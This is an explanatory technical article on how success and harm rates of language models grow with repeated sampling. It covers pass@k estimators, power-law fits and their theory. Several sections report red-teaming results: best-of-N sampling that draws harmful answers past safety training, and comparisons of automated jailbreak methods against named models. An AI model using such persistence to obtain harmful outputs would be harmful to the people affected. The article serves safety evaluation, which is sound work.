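# Predicting how language-model success and harm rates grow with repeated sampling

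## Repeated attempts and how success over them is counted

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

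Repeated sampling means sending a model the same prompt many times and judging all the answers. It can greatly increase the chance that at least one answer is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer code, solved 28.8% of the test problems with one answer per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Repeated sampling also increases the chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in ten thousand attempts, and a popular product handles far more requests than that.

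An attempt is one answer drawn at random for a given prompt (papers also write sample, trial or rollout). A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the attempt counts as a success, or as harmful. Each prompt therefore has a single-attempt probability, p, which is the chance that one attempt produces the outcome in question. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, model every attempt as a toss of a coin whose unknown bias stays the same from one toss to the next, though the result may differ.

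These probabilities vary widely across the problems in a single test. Chen and colleagues give three examples from HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex had a 0.9 chance of writing a correct program to add one to every number in a list, a 0.17 chance for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.005 chance for undoing a simple scrambling of a string.

All of these numbers, including p, depend on the model, the temperature, the software around the model and the grader, as well as on the problem. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred, since a higher temperature produces more varied answers, which helps when only one has to be right. The business-workflow benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) counts a system error during an attempt as a failure,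 so an unreliable connection lowers p.

### From one attempt to k attempts

An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so for a single prompt

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the formula in just this way. While k times p is small, pass@k is close to k times p, and doubling the attempts roughly doubles the chance. After that the curve bends, because additional successes increasingly fall on batches that already contain one. Applied to the three Codex problems, the formula gives:

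| Attempts (k) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.17 | p = 0.005 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 35.8% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 84.5% | 4.9% | 63.1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 39.4% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The last column is what a benchmark reports: the average of pass@k over all its prompts. The order of operations matters here. Someone who averaged the three probabilities first would get p = 0.358, and putting that into the formula gives 98.8% for ten attempts, where the true average is 63.1%. Milletarì and Kundu accordingly compute the measure for each task and only then average. For a large set of prompts, the average becomes an integral over the difficulty distribution f(p), which describes how the single-attempt probabilities are spread:

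pass@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

Some papers call this average "coverage". *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the fraction of problems that at least one attempt solves. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer to call it an average success rate, because "coverage" suggests that a problem either is or is not solvable in k attempts, when each problem has some chance of being solved.

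For harmful answers, the same quantity is usually called attack success rate, or ASR@k. The grader checks for a harmful answer instead of a correct one, and p is the chance of harm on one attempt. The formula and the averaging stay the same.

The practical meaning of pass@k differs between success and harm. A user with a hundred candidate programs, one of them correct, still has to find that one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the tests in advance and picks the best of k answers. For a version of Codex that they had trained further, the oracle scored 77.5% with a hundred attempts, while choosing the answer with the highest average probability per token under the model scored 44.5%. Harm often requires only that the model produce the answer once.

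The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) states both assumptions and lists the cases they exclude: a model that reflects on its earlier failures, code repair guided by error messages, and adversaries who adapt their prompt to the last refusal. In all of these cases, each attempt depends on the previous one, and p changes as the attempts proceed.

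Saying that a model can produce an answer means little without stating k, the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible sequence of tokens a non-zero probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts.

### Estimating pass@k from a batch of attempts

We cannot observe p directly. The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each prompt and record whether any succeeded, as Kulal and colleagues did in 2019. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. At p = 0.2 and k = 5, the true pass@k is 0.672, but a single prompt scores either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.47.

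Chen and colleagues make more attempts than k (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100) and use all of them. If s of b attempts succeed, their estimate for the prompt is

1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of b. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts, two succeed, and the question is pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts out of ten, and 56 of them use only the eight failures. So the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. Multiplying 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 gives the same 0.222 for the fraction, and software should compute it that way, because the numbers of combinations soon become unmanageably large.

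Another method is to put the observed success rate directly into the formula for pass@k, which gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.672. This plug-in estimate treats the five attempts as draws with replacement from the ten, so a group of five can include the same failure more than once and may not contain five separate attempts.

The plug-in estimate is too low on average, although its value here, 0.672, is exactly right if p is 0.2. The evaluator does not know p, and another ten attempts at the same prompt might well produce no success, or four. Averaged over all possible results of ten attempts at p = 0.2, weighted by their probability, the estimate of Chen and colleagues is 0.672, the true value, while the plug-in estimate is 0.594. An unlucky batch raises the estimated chance of total failure by more than a lucky batch lowers it, so the errors do not cancel. Chen and colleagues found that the shortfall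 persists even with more than five times k attempts, and that plug-in scores can seem to improve merely because the evaluator drew more answers.

Their own estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average whatever p is. Any particular group of k different attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages over all such groups, and averaging quantities with the same expected value leaves that value unchanged.

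This is also why b must be at least k. With ten attempts there are no groups of fifty to average over, and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. The expected value of any quantity computed from the results of b attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most b, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. So when k exceeds b, no estimator can be right on average for every p.

When no attempt succeeds, both estimates are zero for every k, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not show that p is zero. In the string-unscrambling problem, at p = 0.005, a hundred attempts would all fail 61% of the time, yet a thousand attempts would almost certainly solve it.

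### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is the right standard for a program that searches for a proof. But a customer who asks an airline's software agent to change a booking wants it to work every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests such agents with simulated retail and airline customers, therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For one task, pass^k is p^k, and its unbiased estimate is C(s, k) / C(b, k).

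The gap between the two measures grows quickly with the number of attempts. With p = 0.9 and ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is almost 100%, while the chance that all ten succeed is 35%.

In the retail tasks, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt and about 25% of the time on all eight of eight attempts. They correctly read this as inconsistency, but the figures also reflect how much difficulty varied across tasks. If every task had had a 61% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. The actual average was 25% because the agent nearly always completed some tasks and seldom completed others.

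Whether a model appears to have improved can depend on the measure an evaluator chooses. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after further training with reinforcement learning, using the benchmark from *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which has 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each. The training raised the single-attempt success rate in all five business areas, including from 0.479 to 0.624 in banking support. The overall difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero at pass@5 and had nearly vanished at pass@20. They interpret this to mean that training mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes.

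A model avoids harm over k attempts only if it avoids harm in each of them, so ASR@k is one minus pass^k, where success means refusing. A model that refuses a certain prompt 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of refusing it a thousand times in a row.

### Many attempts at one prompt, many prompts once each

So far k has counted attempts at the same prompt. A deployed model also answers many different prompts once each, and n is the number of these prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of prompts with deployed models that process billions a day. They call p the elicitation probability and define two measures of risk over the n prompts.

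Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one harmful output occurs when the model answers each prompt once. If prompt i has probability p_i, it equals

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Worst-query risk is the largest single p_i among the n prompts.

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is exactly 1. The chance of at least one is 63%, since there is a 37% chance of none. That 63% includes about a 26% chance of two or more. A test that used a thousand of these prompts, answered once each, would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer.

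When all prompts share the same p, aggregate risk over n prompts and pass@k over k attempts are the same calculation, so the two scales are easy to confuse. The calculations differ when p varies across prompts. Suppose a second deployment has one prompt with a 63% chance of a harmful answer and 999,999 prompts with no chance of one. Its aggregate risk is also 63%, but its worst-query risk is 63%, compared with one in a million in the first deployment. A user who sends the worst prompt ten times will almost certainly get a harmful answer in the second deployment, but has a one in a hundred thousand chance of getting one in the first.

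### The forecasting question

An evaluator who spreads a budget of B attempts evenly over m prompts can make B/m attempts at each. More attempts at the same prompts reduce only part of the error in estimating the mean success rate for the wider population of tasks; reducing the rest requires more prompts. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025 for that mean, while accounting for their coming from only 20 tasks gave 0.073.

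Given B attempts to distribute over m prompts, the unbiased estimator covers every k up to B/m, but developers and regulators are interested in pass@k for k far above B/m. Kazdan and colleagues formally state the problem of how to allocate the attempts and which model to fit in order to predict these values. In their experiments, B/m ranges from 1 to 100 and k from 10 to 1,000, and they check the predictions against 10,000 attempts per prompt.

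Ten attempts per prompt can be too few to predict success over a thousand. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of a hundred prompts, and fifty prompts never succeed. Suppose also that the other fifty are easy enough to succeed within a thousand attempts. If the fifty that never succeeded have p = 0, pass@1,000 for the set is 50%. If they have p = 0.001, it is about 82%, even though there was a 61% chance that all 500 attempts at them would fail. The same holds if the fifty are dangerous requests that the model refused all ten times.

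Adding prompts does not remove the ambiguity. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) treats it as a general limitation, because even knowing exactly how often each success count occurs at a fixed number of attempts per prompt generally narrows pass@k at a much larger k only to a range. Giving the hard prompts a larger share of the budget does not by itself remove the limitation. Any single-number forecast therefore needs an assumption about how the very small values of p are distributed.

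## What happens to success and harm rates as attempts increase

### Task success in 2024

In 2024 Brown and colleagues measured how much success rates rise on five sets of tasks when a model makes up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. They used 128 mathematics word problems from each of GSM8K and MATH. From MiniF2F they used 130 problems that require proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real issues from public software projects, to be fixed by editing the project's code. Two Llama 3 models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, made 10,000 attempts at every problem in the first four sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheaper and weaker model than the leading ones of the time, made 250 attempts at every software issue.

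Pass@k rose smoothly on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system then available, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. This comparison favors DeepSeek, because the other system had only one attempt per issue and would presumably also have improved with 250.

Brown and colleagues also tried smaller and older models on two of the sets, and some of those gains were much larger in proportion:

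| Model | Task set | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

These rates still rise far more slowly than the formula for a single prompt would predict. If Gemma-2B's chance of success per attempt had been 0.02% on every CodeContests problem, it would have solved 86% of them in 10,000 attempts instead of 7.1%. Its chance on most of the problems must have been much lower than the 0.02% average. The Pythia models solved none of the problems, and Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute this to how little code was in the models' training data.

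GSM8K and MATH grade only the final answer, so a model could score through lucky guesses over thousands of attempts. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 of the smaller Llama's GSM8K answers that matched the answer key and judged over 90% of it valid, including most of the reasoning on problems the model rarely solved. This is weaker evidence about Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose 57% on MATH may well include guesses.

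Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the smaller Llama's pass@k on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the automatic method of choosing a final answer that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. One such method picks the most common answer, so it misses a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

Where tests can pick out the right answer, repeated sampling can save money. Brown and colleagues compared costs on SWE-bench Lite at the prices of the time, using the same agent software for each model. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o, and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the cheaper model is not always the better choice. For a fixed amount of computation, the smaller Llama beat the larger one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, but the larger one was almost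 always ahead on CodeContests.

### The shape of the curve

Brown and colleagues found that one formula describes most of their curves:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each model and task set. At k = 1 the right-hand side equals a, so a sets the score at one attempt, and b sets how fast the score improves. Every tenfold increase in k multiplies −log(pass@k) by 10^(−b). This is a power law, so it plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. When pass@k is high, −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to 1 − pass@k, so the formula describes how the share of unsolved problems shrinks.

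For the SWE-bench Lite figures of 0.159 and 0.56, the negative logarithms are 1.84 and 0.58. A curve through these two points has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. At five attempts it gives 26.9%, fairly close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. Extended to 2,500 attempts, it gives 70%, but no measurement supports that number.

On a given task, models from the same family produced curves of similar shape, shifted left or right along the logarithmic axis, so a weaker model needed roughly a fixed multiple of a stronger model's attempts to reach the same score.

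Brown and colleagues describe the fit as less exact than the laws that relate a model's performance to its training compute, and the smaller Llama's curve on MiniF2F visibly departs from the formula. The formula also approaches 100% as k grows, which cannot be right for a set that contains even one impossible problem. The larger Llama failed all 10,000 attempts at exactly one GSM8K problem, and the answer key for that problem was wrong. The next section discusses why averages over many prompts should follow a power law at all.

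### Task success in 2026

An attempt by a current model at a hard problem can last for days and cost hundreds of dollars, so evaluators make far fewer attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

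Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent software. Over all attempts, including those in the first run, Astra settled five of the 68:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

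Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating the five as a benchmark score, because budgets, agent software and the number of attempts all varied. For the same reason, two and five are not points on a pass@k curve.

Some of the increase came from longer attempts. Astra's real prices were about twice what the evaluation software had assumed, so attempts in the first run could spend around $550 before stopping. Astra disproved conjecture 1 in that run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score because it cost more than $300. The proof of conjecture 571 cost more than the first run allowed for any attempt. Only conjecture 548 looks like a gain from trying again. The attempt in the first run failed after spending about $550, and another succeeded for $363, though perhaps with different agent software.

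The additional successes cost more on average than the first ones. The first run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per settled conjecture. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per settled conjecture.

Astra settled two of the conjectures on every attempt. It failed to settle 56 others, completing two to five attempts at each and 172 in total. If each of those attempts had a 1% chance of success, Astra would still fail all 172 of them 18% of the time, but a hundred attempts at each conjecture would settle about 35 of the 56. Adamczewski and Bloom want someone to measure systematically how many more conjectures a model settles when it gets more attempts or more money for each one.

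One model's failure in a few attempts also poorly predicted whether other solvers would fail. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's public results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

Luck on the first attempt can distort a curve that covers only a few attempts. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software engineering for agents that operate a computer, includes three attempts by Astra at each of 29 tasks in its Game category. Astra solved 11 tasks on the first attempt (37.9%), 17 within two attempts (58.6%), and 18 within three (62.1%). The large jump at the second attempt is partly due to luck. Astra solved ten tasks all three times and another eight once or twice, but it solved only one of those eight on the first attempt. Averaged over all three attempts, the single-attempt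 rate must be between 44% and 52%. A curve that used this average, as the unbiased estimator does, would start higher and rise less.

In some cases extra attempts add very little. *CurveShift* (2026) compares an older group of models with a newer one. On hard problems, the older models succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts and solved only 7.0% of cases within ten. A simulation with independent attempts had predicted 19.6%, and *CurveShift* rejects that simulation because it could not reproduce the data. Even if the attempts did not influence one another, the shortfall could arise if the older models had good odds on a few of the hard problems and almost none on the rest. The newer models solved 27.6% in a single attempt, far more than the older models solved in ten. Ten attempts is few compared with the thousands that Brown and colleagues tried.

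A flattening curve can also suggest a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, covers 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a separate collection of difficult mathematics problems. Each doubling of the number of runs raised pass@k by less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that it would never reach 50%. Across every run of every model Epoch AI had tested, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and it guessed that further runs would stop short of 70%. Later models have scored far higher. The estimate may have been right about the models of 2025, but it did not hold as a limit for later ones.

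### Harmful answers to plain requests

Harm rates increase in the same way, often from a much lower start. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and sent them to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. All five models had received safety training, and they sent the requests unaltered, with no attempt to get around the training.

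Each model answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. Another language model, trained as a grader, scored every answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
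| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The first column measures greedy answers, in which the software always picks the most likely next token, with no random draw. It is therefore not ASR@1. A model that complies with a request one time in five may still refuse in its greedy answer, and the request then counts as safe in that column. The average single-attempt probability at a temperature of 1 could be higher or lower than the greedy figure.

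The second column shows that many requests have a small but real chance of a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful greedy answers to five of the 313 requests, but after 10,000 attempts it had given a harmful answer at least once to about three quarters of the 313.

Mistakes by the grader could explain part of the result. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders are fallible, and rare mistakes add up when a single harmful verdict in 10,000 answers is enough to count against a request. If the grader wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would end up in the second column. The error rate is unlikely to be that high for every model, because Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% allows at most about one false alarm in 50,000 answers if they fall evenly across the requests. At that rate, false alarms could account for a large part of Olmo-3-7B's figure but only a minor part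 of Llama-3.1-8B's. The grader might still make more mistakes on one model's style of refusal than on another's.

Angell and colleagues tested fairly small models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer, and used only single requests, not conversations. The percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to the leading commercial systems, whose rates could be much lower or, for some requests, higher.

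The curve seems to have the same mathematical form for harm as for tasks. According to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks on commercial models follow the same form as Brown and colleagues' task curves. However, the slope varied widely with the attack, the model and the grader, and nobody knew it in advance.

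### When the order changes with the number of attempts

If two models' ASR curves have different slopes, the curves can cross. Suppose one model complies half the time with 2% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while another has a 0.1% chance of complying with any given harmful request on each attempt. At one attempt, the first model's ASR is ten times higher, at 1% against 0.1%. From 21 attempts onwards, the second model's ASR is higher. At a thousand attempts, the first model's ASR is about 2%, which is its maximum, while the second's is about 63%.

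Angell and colleagues found a crossing of this kind between two real models. With few attempts, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer of the requests than Qwen2.5-7B did. After 1,000 attempts per request, the order had reversed, and by 10,000 the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully was ten percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-7B's.

The ranking of attack methods can also reverse, and after far fewer attempts. Feng and colleagues tested two automated methods, text augmentation and ADV-LLM, against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 159 harmful requests. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate at one attempt, but text augmentation had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 200 attempts, text augmentation had succeeded on 83.3% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 66.9%. At 1,000 attempts, the figures were 92.6% and 75.2%. Between 200 and 1,000 attempts, the share of requests without a successful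 attack fell by more than half for text augmentation and by a quarter for ADV-LLM.

A second grader gave lower figures at 1,000 attempts (88.6% and 72.2%), but the order of the two methods was the same. Changing the model had a bigger effect than changing the grader. Against Llama-3.1-8B, ADV-LLM was ahead at 1,000 attempts according to both graders, perhaps because its developers had trained it on a closely related Llama model. A ranking of attack methods therefore applies only to the model and number of attempts tested.

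Comparisons of capability have the same difficulty. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent trained with reinforcement learning did worse on one category of tasks than the model it started from when each had a single attempt. The trained agent moved ahead at about four attempts, and its lead was still growing at 64. Training can also have the opposite effect, raising success at one attempt while lowering it at 256. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) investigates why this happens.

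For safety, the right number of attempts to measure depends on who is sending the requests. If every user sends a request once, the expected number of harmful answers is the number of requests multiplied by the average single-attempt probability. ASR@1 measures that average, so it is the right measure for a deployment of any size, provided the test requests resemble the real ones. In the invented example above, the first model would then produce ten times as many harmful answers as the second. But ASR@1 alone doesn't measure the risk from someone who is prepared to send the same request a thousand times. That person would fail on 98% of requests with the first model but succeed on most requests with the second.

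To claim that one model is safer than another against persistent misuse, a developer would therefore need to measure or forecast harm rates at the number of attempts a persistent user might make. The same applies to a claim that a new version is safer than the old one, because a change in training could lower the harm rate at one attempt but increase the number of requests that have a small chance of getting a harmful answer.

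Testing each request only once also makes it hard to distinguish between models that rarely give harmful answers. Phi-4 gave harmful greedy answers to three of the 313 requests and Llama-3.1-8B to five, but a slightly different choice of requests could have erased that gap. After 10,000 attempts per request, the harm rates were 27.1% for Phi-4 and 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

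## Why the average follows a power law when each prompt does not

For a single prompt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially rather than as a power law. With p = 0.01, the first hundred attempts cut that chance to 37%, and each further hundred cuts it to 37% of its previous value. Under a power law, each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. If going from 10 attempts to 100 halves the failure rate, halving it again takes a total of 1,000. Yet Brown and colleagues found a power law when they averaged over many problems, and Hughes and colleagues found one for harmful answers. In 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues asked how an average of exponential curves could take this shape.

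Both power laws are for −log(pass@k), which is close to the failure rate when pass@k is high. For a single prompt, it should therefore also fall exponentially with k, so using the logarithm does not explain the power laws.

### Checking the individual prompts

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the data behind both findings. They used Brown and colleagues' data on attempts by Pythia, a family of small open models, at 128 MATH problems. They also used Hughes and colleagues' data on attacks against versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, with 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful requests. The curves for individual problems and requests fell exponentially, while the average over the whole set followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B.

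The check on individual prompts is weaker evidence for exponential curves than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues used the estimator of Chen and colleagues. That estimator ignores the order of the successes and, given more than a few of them, produces a nearly exponential curve from almost any data. The better reason to expect exponential curves is that the software samples each attempt independently from an unchanged model.

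The harm data are also weak because each request's estimated probability rests on very few successes. Hughes and colleagues attacked each request in batches of 60 attempts and stopped once they had succeeded or after 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that describing these attempts as independent is not fully correct, but they consider the error minor.

The average curves have quite different slopes. For Pythia, the fitted exponent b rises from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. For text attacks, it ranges from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. Halving −log(pass@k) takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, or about 36 times as many for the smallest Pythia model, 6.5 times for the largest, and four times for harmful answers from GPT-4o mini.

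### Easy prompts drop out first

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) defines the hardness of a prompt as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance (1 − 1/e) of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the hardness is −1/ln(1 − p), or roughly 1/p when p is small. A prompt with p = 0.1 has a hardness of about ten, and one with p = 0.001 about a thousand.

After a thousand attempts, a model will almost certainly have solved a prompt with p = 0.01, since the chance that every attempt fails is 0.004%. It will probably not have solved a prompt with p = 0.0001, for which that chance is 90%. So the prompts still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the average failure rate depends on how many such prompts the set contains.

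Multiplying k by ten divides this cutoff by ten. Suppose half as many prompts lie below the cutoff each time it drops tenfold. Then every tenfold increase in attempts halves the average failure rate, which is a power law with b = 0.3. Each prompt still follows its own exponential curve, but the prompts that remain are harder and harder, so the average falls more and more slowly.

### The two theorems

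Schaeffer and colleagues turn this reasoning into two theorems about the difficulty distribution f(p). The first assumes that, for p close to zero,

f(p) ≈ C · p^(b−1)

where C and b are positive constants. It follows that, for large k,

1 − pass@k ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

and −log(pass@k) approaches the same expression. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Here it only contributes a constant, such as Γ(1) = 1 or Γ(0.5) = 1.77.

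Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p) over all p. When k is large, (1 − p)^k is tiny unless p is around 1/k or smaller, so only the part of f near zero matters, and C · p^(b−1) can stand in for it. In that region (1 − p)^k is almost exactly e^(−kp). Substituting z = kp turns the integral into

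C · k^(−b) · ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz

with z running from zero to infinity. The remaining integral no longer contains k, and it is the definition of Γ(b).

The second theorem is the converse. If −log(pass@k) ≈ A · k^(−b) for large k, then near zero the difficulty distribution must behave as

f(p) ≈ (A / Γ(b)) · p^(b−1)

This requires f to be reasonably smooth near zero and no share of the prompts to have p exactly equal to zero. A later section covers the case where this second condition fails.

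The exponent therefore depends only on how the density behaves near zero. If b is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero and very hard prompts are plentiful. A density that is level and positive at zero gives b = 1, and one that thins out towards zero gives b above 1. Schaeffer and colleagues show that even a uniform distribution produces a power law, provided its range begins at zero.

### A worked example with the Beta distribution

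The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe probabilities that vary from prompt to prompt. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

The Beta distribution has mean α/(α + β). Its density is roughly proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, so the power law's exponent b equals α. Other papers make the same assumption. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), for example, uses it to derive a power law for pass@k.

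With α = 1 and β = 99, the density is 99 · (1 − p)^98 and the mean is 1%. Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^k and integrating gives an average failure rate of 99/(99 + k), so

pass@k = k / (99 + k)

The table compares this set with one in which p is 1% for every prompt. The last column shows a third set with the same mean but a smaller exponent, b = 0.3, which is closer to the slopes measured on real models.

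| Attempts (k) | p = 1% for every prompt | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.3, 29.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 91% | 66% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 99% | 83% |

All three sets have the same pass@1, and an evaluator with ten attempts per prompt could easily miss the difference in pass@k. At a thousand attempts, the Beta(1, 99) set has about 2,000 times as many unsolved prompts as the set where p is always 1%.

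The 1/k cutoff rule works well here. In the Beta(1, 99) set, 9.4% of prompts have p below 0.001, and 9.0% of prompts remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

As Meir and colleagues note, a problem the model has already failed several times is more likely to be hard. In the Beta(1, 99) set, the average chance of success on the next attempt starts at 1%. It is 0.5% among prompts the model has failed a hundred times and 0.09% among those it has failed a thousand times. In the set where p is always 1%, the chance stays at 1% regardless of past failures.

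Very hard prompts also make the average number of attempts misleading. If p is always 1%, a prompt takes 100 attempts on average to succeed. In the Beta(1, 99) set, half the prompts succeed within 99 attempts, but the average is infinite because a few prompts need so many more. Meir and colleagues consider an infinite average the common case for language models, since the measured exponents are mostly below 1. They prove that cycling through the unsolved problems, with one attempt at each per pass, solves the most problems for a fixed number of attempts.

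The example also shows how late the power law can set in. With C = 99 and b = 1, the first theorem gives a failure rate of 99/k. At 10,000 attempts this is 0.99%, close to the exact rate of 0.98%, but at 100 attempts it is 99%, when the exact rate is 50%. On logarithmic axes, the curve of −log(pass@k) bends downwards before it settles into a straight line. A line drawn through the points at 1 and 100 attempts therefore has a slope of 0.41 instead of 1, and predicts 90% success at 10,000 attempts instead of 99%.

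The theorems therefore do not explain why some real curves look straight from the first attempt. Pythia-160M reaches 57% on MATH after 10,000 attempts, which is far from the range where pass@k is close to 1. The bend may also explain some of the difference in slope between Pythia models. If a larger model is further along a similar curve, it will have a steeper straight-line fit over the same range of k.

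### What the measured probabilities support

If the explanation is right, the single-attempt probabilities in a data set should give the same exponent as its average curve. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by fitting a Kumaraswamy distribution, a close relative of the Beta, to the estimated probabilities. They added a parameter for the largest probability in the set because it was often only 0.01 or 0.1. For Pythia, the exponent from the fitted distribution agreed closely with the slope of the average curve. The agreement was worse for the harm data, and they suspect this is because sampling stopped at the first success.

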